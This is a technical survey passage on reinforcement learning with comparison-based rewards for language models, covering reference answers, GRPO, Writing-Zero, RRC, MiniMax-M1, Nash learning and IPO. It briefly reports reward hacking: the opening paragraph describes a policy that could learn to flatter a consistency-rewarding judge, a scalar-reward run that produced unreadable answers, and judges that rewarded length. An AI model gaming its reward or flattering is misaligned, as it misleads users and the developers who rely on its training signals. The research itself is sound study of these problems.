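The reward for judging measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that always preferred the more flattering answer would agree with its own ranking every time and receive the full reward, while the policy learned to flatter. The outside judges' verdicts suggest that nothing this severe happened in these runs, but they lasted only a few dozen steps, which may be too few for such a bias to build up.

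## Rewards from comparing answers with reference answers

When a policy's answers are compared only with one another, their average win rate is always one half, and a group of bad answers still has a winner. Comparing them with a fixed reference answer can solve both problems, because the policy's win rate can rise and bad answers can all lose. But the training signal then depends on the choice of reference, because the policy soon learns to beat a weak one every time and may never beat a very strong one.

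### From a verdict to a reward

When a judge model compares an answer with a single reference answer, the developer has to assign a number to each possible verdict. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its reasoning model, uses 1, 0 and −1.

GRPO makes the two scales equivalent. If a group of four answers has two wins, a tie and a loss, both scales give advantages of 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The tie has a negative advantage because the group's average reward is higher than the reward for a tie. The scale does matter if the developer adds another reward, such as one for correct formatting, or uses PPO, where a wider range of rewards makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

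The reward can also be the judge's probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference answer. Pairwise-RL uses its anchor as the reference, and *GRAM* (2025) uses an answer that a language model writes.

With several references, the judge compares each answer with all of them:

reward = references beaten / number of references

Comparing each of eight answers with one reference answer takes eight comparisons. A round-robin, which compares every pair of the eight answers, takes 28, so using references requires fewer comparisons only if there are three or fewer references.

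The number of references also affects which policy earns more reward. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes, one policy always writes answers of quality 5, and another writes answers of quality 9 on 80% of attempts and quality 3 on the rest. Against one reference of quality 4, the first policy always wins and the second wins 80% of the time, so training favours the first. Against references of quality 4, 6 and 8, the first policy wins a third of its comparisons and the second wins 80%, so training favours the second. With a single reference and a perfect judge, a policy gains nothing from beating the reference by a wide margin instead of a narrow one. Real judges make mistakes, so a wider margin makes a win somewhat more likely.

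### Where the reference comes from

| Source of the reference | What earns a reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person or a stronger model | Beating an outside standard | The policy may almost never win at first |
| The starting model | Improving on the model as it was before training | The reference soon becomes too easy |
| The current policy | Beating what the policy would typically write now | The win rate doesn't show progress |
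| A random answer from the same group | Beating another of the policy's current attempts | An unusually good or bad reference distorts the update |

The policy can beat a strong reference answer with a completely different text, as long as the judge prefers it. Lei and colleagues compared this use of references with further fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the same references. Fine-tuning left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on three writing benchmarks almost unchanged (82.2 before, 82.0 after), while reinforcement learning against the references raised it to 84.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning left the average at about 84.0 and reinforcement learning raised it to 87.3.

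If the reference is a random answer from the starting model, the policy wins about half of its comparisons when training begins, which gives GRPO many groups that contain both wins and losses. If the reference comes from the current policy, the win rate stays near one half throughout training. Developers usually generate this second kind of reference without random sampling, so it is roughly the policy's most likely answer. In both cases the model generates its own reference, so only the judge provides outside information about quality.

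### When the policy nearly always wins

Suppose each prompt has one reference answer, the policy's answers beat it 95% of the time, and the developer samples eight answers per prompt. If the results are independent, the policy wins all eight comparisons in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups. All eight rewards in such a group are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from it.

In another 28% of groups, exactly one answer loses. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven winners get 0.38 each, however much they differ in quality. Many of these losses may also be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the answers that deserve to win, more than half of the losses are mistakes.

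| Win rate against the reference | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The figures are the same when the reference is too strong, so a policy that wins only 5% of its comparisons loses all eight in 66% of groups. The real shares are probably higher than in the table, because win rates differ between prompts. An average of 95% may combine many prompts where the policy always wins with a few where the comparison is close.

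Using probabilities as rewards avoids exact ties but doesn't solve the problem. If the judge gives all eight answers probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, GRPO scales those small differences up to the same spread as large ones, as it did with the sigmoid reward.

Programs that check answers cause the same kind of saturation. Zhou and colleagues observed that groups with only correct solutions became more common as their policy improved. The benefit of running tournaments in such groups also grew steadily during training.

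### A spread of references or a moving one

One remedy is to use references of different quality. If the policy beats four references 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, the chance that all eight answers beat the same number of references is below 0.2%. This is true whether the results against different references are independent or depend only on how good each answer is.

The spread in quality among the references matters more than the number of references. If all four were as weak as the first and the judge made no mistakes, an answer that beat one would beat them all, and 66% of groups would still have equal rewards. A less reliable judge would produce more varied win counts, but the added variation would be noise.

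Another remedy is to replace the reference when it becomes too easy to beat. A new reference that brings the win rate from 95% down to 50% reduces the share of groups without a signal from 66% to less than 1%. But rewards from different stages of training are then no longer comparable. A policy could have a win rate of 60% at both step 100 and step 1,000 despite improving a great deal, and its average reward would drop with each switch to a stronger reference. The developer therefore needs a separate, unchanging test to see whether training is working.

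This loss of comparability does little direct harm to GRPO, because all the answers in a group are usually compared with the same reference. It harms PPO more, because the critic's estimate for a prompt is too high after a stronger reference replaces the old one. Giving the critic the reference as input, as Pairwise-RL does, would reduce this problem.

### References that get stronger during training

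Lei and colleagues used moving references to train models to write long articles. Before training, the starting model and four stronger ones (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) answered each prompt. A judge model trained to grade writing scored the five answers, and the researchers sorted them from worst to best. They discarded prompts on which all the stronger models scored badly, then kept the remaining prompts with the largest gap in score between the starting model's answer and the best one.

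Each prompt starts with its weakest reference, which is about as good as the policy's own answers. Once the policy beats a reference a single time, the next one replaces it, and the method never goes back to a weaker one. A policy that beats a reference only 30% of the time will therefore pass it after about three attempts on average. Some prompts may move on to references that the policy has little chance of beating.

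The judge always reads the reference first and the policy's answer second. Lei and colleagues chose this order because judges often favour the first answer, so the policy has to write something better to win. Using a single order also means the judge reads each pair once instead of twice. But this order would help the policy if the judge favoured the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly did with summaries in the *BayesJudge* tests. Either bias applies to every answer to the prompt, so it mostly makes the reference harder or easier to beat and has less effect on which of the policy's answers look best.

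The wording of the judge's prompt can similarly shift the standard. A prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the policy's answer first and describes it as one that "may need improvement", and the other as a high-quality reference. These labels could bias the judge towards the reference, although the prompt also explains when the policy's answer may be better.

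In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues kept the references fixed and varied their quality. The table shows the Qwen model's scores on WritingBench, a broad test of writing tasks.

| Fixed reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.7 |
| The model's own answer | 86.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 |
| Best available answer to each prompt | 82.5 |

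Training against the strongest references left the policy worse than before. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy winning so rarely early on that training became unstable. They also report that a policy trained against its own earlier answers soon beat them so often that it stopped improving. Yet it finished only 0.2 points below the policy trained against Qwen-Plus, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. In this experiment, a reference that was too strong did much more harm than one that was too weak, though the weak reference might have done more harm in a longer run.

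Moving references gave the best results. Across three benchmarks, the average score was 83.4 with references of mixed quality and no schedule, 83.8 with two fixed stages of difficulty and 84.5 with moving references. The starting model scored 82.2, so the 1.1-point advantage of moving references over mixed references with no schedule was nearly half of the total gain. Repeated evaluations showed that the scores are fairly stable, but another training run might have given a different gap between the methods.

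In the same study, training on a judge's absolute scores raised the WritingBench result from 83.7 to 84.5, while training on comparisons with Qwen-Plus's answers raised it to 87.0. Some of the difference may come from the information in the reference answer rather than from comparison itself, because only the comparison judge had a good answer to read. Testing a scoring judge with the same reference in its prompt would have helped separate the two effects.

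The result changed little with a different training algorithm or judge. Training with GRPO instead of PPO gave the same average, and replacing the Qwen-Plus judge with DeepSeek-V3 lowered it by only 0.2 points. All three benchmarks rely on language models as judges, a common weakness of such tests, but people who compared answers to 100 prompts also preferred the trained models to the fine-tuned ones more often than the reverse. Preparing the data cost about $609 in fees for other companies' models, and judge calls cost about $54 per training run.

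### A random answer from the same group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses no references prepared in advance. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference for the others. For each pair of answer and reference, the judge writes principles for the task and a critique, then scores both from 0 to 10. The answer gets +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. If the judge repeats the comparison, the answer has to win every time to get +1.

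These values serve directly as advantages, with no mean subtraction or division by a standard deviation. Two answers from the same policy are equally likely to win, so wins and losses should balance on average if every comparison has a clear winner. When ties and split votes also count as −1, the average advantage falls below zero.

The method approximates a round-robin with fewer comparisons. For a group of sixteen answers, a single update takes about 15 comparisons instead of 120. An answer that would beat 11 of the other 15 gets an average advantage of (11 − 4) / 15, or 0.47, over all possible references. However, the quality of a single update depends on which answer is drawn as the reference. If it is one of the worst, nearly all the others get +1, including mediocre ones.

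To limit this problem, Jia and colleagues discard a group if 13 or more of the sixteen verdicts are the same. If the judge ranked the answers in a strict order, this rule would discard the group whenever the reference was among roughly the best three or the worst three. That would waste more than a third of the groups after the policy had written the answers and the judge had compared them.

Jia and colleagues first considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference. That answer became outdated as the policy improved, and comparisons with it became too easy. A random answer from the current group is always about as good as the policy's other answers.

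They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for Chinese creative writing, one starting from the base model and the other from a version already fine-tuned on examples. For comparison, they also trained both starting models with a scalar reward model and GRPO. The table gives scores from a separate reward model that they trained on human preferences for their test prompts.

| Starting model | Before training | Scalar reward, GRPO | Random reference |
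|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

Training the base model with the scalar reward ended in reward hacking, with answers that were largely unreadable. That model still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, higher than the 8.29 scored by the model trained with random references. The model trained with random references also wrote only about a seventh as much text explaining how well its answer met the request.

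Human readers compared answers to 166 prompts from the models whose training began with fine-tuning. They preferred the model trained with random references 47 times and its starting point 13 times, and rated the other 106 pairs equal. When they compared the same model with the one trained with the scalar reward, they preferred it 28 times and the scalar-reward model 18 times, and rated 120 pairs equal. The first difference is clear, but the second could be due to chance.

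The judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model, which had learned from far more data. A policy can therefore do better with a less accurate reward, perhaps because the policy finds fewer ways to exploit that reward. But the two training methods differ in whether the reward comes from comparisons, whether the judge writes a critique, and which algorithm updates the policy, so the experiment can't show how much the random reference contributed.

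*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developed at the Chinese company Baidu, uses a variation in which each answer is compared with its own random opponent from the group and gets +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. It adds penalties for the wrong length and for planning a short text or not planning a long one, and GRPO standardises the total. This prevents a single unusual reference from affecting the whole group. However, because the opponents differ, a mediocre answer with a weak opponent can get a higher reward than a good one with a strong opponent.

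### A fixed set of references

*Tournament Style RL*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a small set of reference answers of varying quality. The researchers rank the set before training and keep it fixed. The judge compares each answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. Across four subjective tasks and two models, the method gave clearly better results than existing approaches, and people who compared the outputs without knowing their source also preferred those from this method.

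The paper likens this reward to an Elo rating. Elo also accounts for the strength of each opponent, but here every answer is compared with the same references, so counting wins ranks the answers in the same order as fitted Bradley-Terry strengths would. Using several references also limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. With eight references, one wrong verdict changes the reward by an eighth, while with a single reference it turns a win into a loss.

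In *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed set of reference answers against a round-robin, in which answers are compared with each other. They began by training a scalar reward model and a comparison judge on the same preferences. The judge was much better at picking the preferred answer, but using its probabilities as rewards produced a policy only slightly better than the one trained with the scalar model.

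They attribute the problem to the judge's probabilities. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict usually follows from the text, so the probability of the final word is close to 0 or 1 even when the answers are similar in quality. When they tested a judge that evaluates one answer at a time, only 11.7% of its probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The probabilities of such a judge therefore add little information about how good an answer is beyond the verdict itself.

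RRC therefore ignores the probabilities and counts wins, in one of two ways. The first, self-competitive ranking, is a round-robin within the group:

reward = 0.1 × other answers beaten

The judge can compare each pair several times and decide by majority vote. The vote margins help to resolve cycles. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so a plain count gives them equal rewards. RRC accepts the most one-sided results first, which puts A above B and B above C. It then drops C's narrow win over A, which contradicts that order. A, B and C then get rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Without this step, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.6 points lower with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

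The second way, anchor-guided ranking, compares each answer with a fixed set of answers written in advance:

reward = 0.1 × anchors beaten

The anchors come from a "reference policy" that doesn't change during training. In the main experiments, each prompt has eight anchors, and the policy being trained writes eight answers. Unlike the references in *Tournament Style RL*, all the anchors come from the same model, so they differ in quality only by chance. A policy that improves enough could beat all eight.

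### What explains RRC's gain

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts. The table shows results for versions that reason before answering, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4's answers, WildBench scores each answer, and MATH-500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
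|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% |
| Judge's probability of beating one reference | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per pair | 40.0% | 57.8 | 47.4% |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% |

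Introducing a reference accounts for at most part of the gain over the scalar model, from 33.2% to 41.3%. The 35.8% baseline already compares each answer with a reference, which the current policy writes without random sampling. The judge was also trained on written human explanations that weren't used to train the scalar model, and these may account for some of the 2.6-point gain from 33.2% to 35.8%.

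The next step, from 35.8% to 39.4%, combines three changes. The reward counts wins instead of using a probability, there are eight references instead of one, and the references no longer change with the policy. This step also uses eight times as many comparisons. Voting then adds 1.9 points and multiplies the number of judge calls by eight again.

A test with 3-billion-parameter reward models shows that extra judge calls are not the main reason RRC outperforms the one-reference baseline. With one call per answer, the baseline scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With as many calls as RRC, it scored 32.8% when a majority vote combined the repeated verdicts and 30.1% when the reward was the average of the probabilities. Counting wins within the group gave 36.4%, and counting wins against anchors gave 35.8%.

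Repeating a comparison with one reference answer makes the verdict more reliable, but the result is still only a win or a loss. Comparing answers with eight references can distinguish one that beats seven of them from one that beats four. This suggests that using several references mattered more than replacing probabilities with verdicts. Confirming this would have required averaging the judge's probabilities over all eight references.

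Chance alone would not easily explain the improvement over the one-reference baseline, since it appears with both sizes of judge and on WildBench, which scores each answer separately. The improvement was smaller for policies that answered without reasoning first. They scored 32.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the baseline, 35.2% with eight anchors and 34.8% with voting, so voting gave no further gain. A Qwen2.5 policy that reasons first, trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, scored 30.9% with the baseline, 34.5% with eight anchors and 35.8% with voting.

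Adding more anchors helped at first, but each increase helped less. Eight or sixteen gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many answers from one model add little variety.

They also argue that fixed anchors are more stable than anchors from the current policy. If the anchors improve along with the policy, the same answer earns less later in training, so the objective keeps changing. In their proof, this change adds a term to the gradient. But ordinary training algorithms treat each reward as a constant and omit that term, so the proof doesn't directly describe a GRPO run. Anchors did slightly better than the round-robin on most benchmarks, with either size of judge. But the researchers never compared fixed anchors with changing ones with the number of anchors held constant, so the experiments don't establish that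 fixed anchors are more stable.

Results were stable for multipliers from 0.05 to 0.5, including the chosen 0.1, and got worse above 1. GRPO cancels any multiplier that applies to the whole reward, but this one probably matters because policies that reason first also receive one point for following the required format, and a large multiplier makes that point count for less.

Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while a round-robin among the eight answers takes 28, although Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method. Training was still faster with anchors, taking 10.6 hours rather than 13.2, possibly because an answer can be compared with its anchors as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the group. Training took 10.5 hours with the one-reference baseline and 8.2 with the scalar model.

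### Reference answers in MiniMax-M1

MiniMax combined rewards based on reference answers with other rewards to train a model that it released. Programs checked mathematics, logic and code. For factual questions whose correct answers can take many forms, a judge graded on a five-level scale how well the model's answer matched the known one. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer, the reward came from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. When an open-ended prompt also set exact constraints, a program checked those separately.

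To get the references, MiniMax had several of its own and other companies' models answer each prompt, and filtered the answers for quality. The company trained the judge partly on verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, and tested it against blind human preferences. Once the judge was ready, a Swiss-system tournament picked the most suitable reference for each prompt.

These precautions didn't stop the judge from favouring long answers. MiniMax varied the lengths in the judge's training data and added examples designed to expose the bias, but judges that looked sound before policy training often still rewarded length during it. The company therefore monitors the policy's output during training and recalibrates the judge immediately if answers get longer without getting better. It also limits extreme reward values.

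*MiniMax-M1* is evidence that this method is practical at scale, but it doesn't establish that the method produces a better model than absolute scores would, because it doesn't compare the two on the same open-ended tasks. MiniMax began training with only the tasks that programs can check and gradually mixed in the open-ended ones.

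## Training on preferences that no scalar reward can represent

A scalar reward model gives each answer one number, so its scores always put the answers in order. A group's comparisons may not fit any single order. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same prompt.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. For a scalar reward to match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

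For a two-to-one majority, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. But the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.69. The loss is lowest when the three gaps are equal, because widening one of them raises the loss on the other two pairs by more than it lowers the loss on its own. Equal gaps that add up to zero must all be zero, so the fitted model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict two thirds each time.

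The scores are equal only because the data are balanced. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit puts A 0.13 above C and C 0.13 above B. Two thirds of the raters still prefer C to A, but a policy trained on this reward will favour A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises ordinary RLHF for this dependence on which pairs are in the data.

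Averaged ratings can't form a cycle, because each answer's average is a single number. If each rater gave 3 points to their favourite answer, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, all three answers would average 2. But averaging requires the raters to use similar scales.

### Differing raters and inconsistent judges

Every rater in this example is consistent, and the cycle appears only in the combined votes. Collecting more votes from the same population would only confirm it. Such cycles are called Condorcet cycles, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

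A single judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If random errors cause the cycle, repeating the comparisons and averaging the verdicts will usually remove it. The cycle will persist if the judge changes criteria from pair to pair, for example by comparing A and B on accuracy, B and C on clarity, and C and A on tone. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) switched criteria in this way to construct a test set of cycles from existing ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. Such a test can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but not how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

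A language model may also behave like a group of raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a single model's cyclic preferences as a mixture of several consistent rankings, where different samples follow different rankings.

How a developer should handle a preference cycle depends on its cause. If each rater is consistent, the cycle reflects real disagreement among them, and the developer has to decide how to treat the people who disagree. A cycle caused by noise is a measurement error, which a method like RRC's use of vote margins can repair, while training a policy to fit the cycle would preserve the error.

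### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an objective that needs no scores. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The objective is

best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

The minimum cannot exceed one half, because π′ could be a copy of π. By a classic theorem of game theory, some policy reaches one half, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. If two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, both choosing this policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by switching.

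In the three-rater example, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy writes A, B and C. The chance of losing to an opponent that always writes A is

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3

because identical answers tie, A beats B two thirds of the time, and A beats C one third of the time. The chances against opponents that always write B or C have the same form, and the three add up to 3/2 whatever the policy does. If none may exceed one half, each must equal one half. The equation for A then gives b = c, the one for B gives c = a, and the solution is one third each.

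Randomising doesn't make any individual answer better. With the 3, 2 and 1 points above, always writing A scores the same on average as choosing at random. But always writing A gives rater 1 their favourite and rater 2 their least favourite every time, while choosing at random gives all three raters the same average score.

The two approaches differ more clearly when the groups are slightly unequal. Suppose 36% of raters share rater 1's ranking and 32% share each of the others. With all pairs equally common, a Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score, and without a KL penalty the policy learns to write only A, even though 64% of raters prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy writes A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. In a similar example, Munos and colleagues show that a tiny change in group sizes can make a reward-trained policy switch completely from one answer to another, while the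 equilibrium shifts gradually.

The two objectives can differ even without a cycle. Munos and colleagues also construct a case where the Bradley-Terry formula fits the preferences perfectly, but limits on the policy keep the policy from always giving the best answer. In that case, the policy with the highest average score loses to another policy, though only by 50.5% to 49.5%.

### Nash learning step by step

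The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, replaces the scalar reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and gives the probability that a rater prefers the first. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The current policy π writes an answer y to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another answer, y′. The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model π₀.
3. The preference model estimates the probability p that a rater prefers y to y′.
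4. The algorithm calculates p − 1/2 − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and makes y more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The last term is the usual KL penalty. Subtracting one half, the result of a tie, provides a baseline without a critic. The opponent's probabilities are proportional to

π(y|x)^(1 − m) × π₀(y|x)^m

where m is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the current policy writes one answer 90% of the time and its only alternative 10%, while the starting model writes each half the time. With m at 0.25, the opponent writes the first answer 84% of the time.

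Setting m to 0 gives self-play, in which the policy competes against itself. When preferences form a cycle, a self-playing policy can cycle too. If it mostly writes A, C wins more often, so it moves towards C, then B, then A again. Mixing in the starting model slows this down. Munos and colleagues prove that, with exact updates to a table of probabilities, the policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, and not only its average over training. After T steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). With the experiment's β of 0.008 and 10,000 steps, this bound is still 12.5, and the proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which takes ordinary gradient steps.

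### Results on summarisation

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a scalar reward model of the same size on about 93,000 comparisons of summaries. The preference model predicted the human choice about 78% of the time at its best, and the reward model about 76%. They then trained policies with different values of m, plus one with ordinary RLHF, and had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the policies' summaries.

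| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (m = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, m = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, m = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Mixture, m = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Mixture, m = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, m = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The starting model (m = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against the starting model alone gave by far the weakest policy, which was the worst even at beating the starting model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the preference model's outputs for that one opponent. Another likely problem is that a policy learns little from comparisons once it wins nearly all of them.

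The best mixture beat RLHF by about 60% to 40%, well outside the sampling error of 2.3 points. But the uneven results from m = 0.125 to 0.375 suggest that training runs also vary by chance. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that one approach is superior, because the two used different models for their rewards and the researchers didn't tune each algorithm separately.

The results also provide little evidence about cycles. The policy trained with m = 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment, so an ordinary ranking would also have put it first. Its advantage may come from the better preference model or from an opponent that improves along with the policy.

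### Self-play on simulated robots

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which has the same goal. SPO rewards each output with its win rate against other samples from the same policy, so the reward changes as the policy does. If the policy in the three-rater example writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the expected win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C, so C becomes more likely. When all three are equally common, each wins half its comparisons, so the reward no longer favors any of them.

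Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the equilibrium. In a simulation with three options and three groups of raters, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a continually updated reward model usually ended with a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on a preference that cycles around a circle, so that each direction loses to the one just ahead of it. At any one time the robot favoured a particular direction, but over the course of training it went round the whole circle and on average covered all directions evenly. A developer who releases only the last version of a language model from such a run wouldn't get the mixture.

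On robot tasks where a true reward existed, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. When the researchers reversed some of the preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out errors over many comparisons. They did not test language models.

### Why DPO still assumes a scalar reward

DPO has no separate reward model, so it can look like a way around the problem. But its derivation starts from a scalar reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

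r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

Each answer still has one score, which depends on how much training has changed the policy's probability of writing it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the result as the best policy for an "implicit reward function". On the balanced cycle, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the policy keeps its starting probabilities. For example, if the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the trained model does the same.

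### What IPO changes

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify another weakness of DPO. Most pairs in a dataset are judged only once, so the preference looks unanimous, and the Bradley-Terry formula can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. DPO can approach that gap by pushing the losing answer's probability towards zero, however strong the KL penalty is. Ordinary RLHF has this problem less, because in practice the reward model doesn't fit the data closely enough to produce such extreme scores.

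They show that if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of beating answers from the policy that generated the data, minus the KL penalty. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises the average probability of winning instead. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. The loss for one comparison is

loss = (log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − log(π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β))²

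With β at 0.1, the last term is 5. Training therefore stops widening the gap once the odds of the preferred answer have risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the data contain the same pair ten times with an 8–2 split, the targets of 5 and −5 average to 3, which raises the odds by a factor of only about 20.

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it still gives each answer a single number, its average chance of beating answers from a fixed policy. If that policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, IPO favours C for the same reason SPO initially does. SPO's reward for C would fall as C became more common, but IPO's stays at 0.57 because the comparison policy never changes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops a version of IPO that trains on fresh answers from the current policy. According to Munos and colleagues,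 this version does approximate the Nash equilibrium.

### How common cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a majority cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. One version of the proof assumes that every rater ranks the answers at random. Under that assumption, three raters produce a cycle among three answers only 5.6% of the time. Real raters agree to some extent, which makes cycles rarer.

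Measurements from people don't suggest that cycles are more common than chance would produce. For *TASTE*, a dataset of judgments about graphic design, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare four images per prompt on a total of nine criteria. Random rankings would produce a majority cycle on 21.1% of prompts, and the observed rate was no higher on any criterion. Some of these cycles would probably disappear with more than five raters per group. The released data contain no cycles within a single designer's choices, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some.

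Judge models produce preference cycles, in roughly a tenth of samples for the Llama 3 judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o in one setting, and fewer cycles for stronger judges than for weaker ones. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites work finding that cycles are also more common among answers of similar quality. Both patterns suggest errors on close calls more than stable cyclic preferences.

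Counting cycles misses milder failures of the Bradley-Terry formula. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 84% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 55% of the time produces no cycle, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three win rates. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore also measures how far each win rate is from the one implied by the other two.

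None of these measurements covers a large, varied group of people judging a language model's answers to contested questions, where stable preference cycles seem most likely. On current evidence, cycles alone are a weak reason to replace scalar rewards.

### Majorities and strong minorities

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the Nash objective without a KL penalty always chooses it. A 51% majority then has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

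| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 raters | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 49 raters | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean of all 100 | 3.04 | 4.49 | 1.98 |

A beats both B and C by 51 votes to 49, so the equilibrium policy always outputs A, which nearly half the raters like least. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same votes gives B the highest reward, because it ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, as the Borda count does in voting. If all pairs are equally common, B wins 74.5% of its comparisons and A wins 51%. Here the scalar reward is higher for the answer with the higher average rating, although the model was fitted only to comparisons.

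That success depends on C being in the data. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A the higher score. The choice between A and B depends on an answer that nobody ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related flaw of the Borda count, that adding similar options can change the winner.

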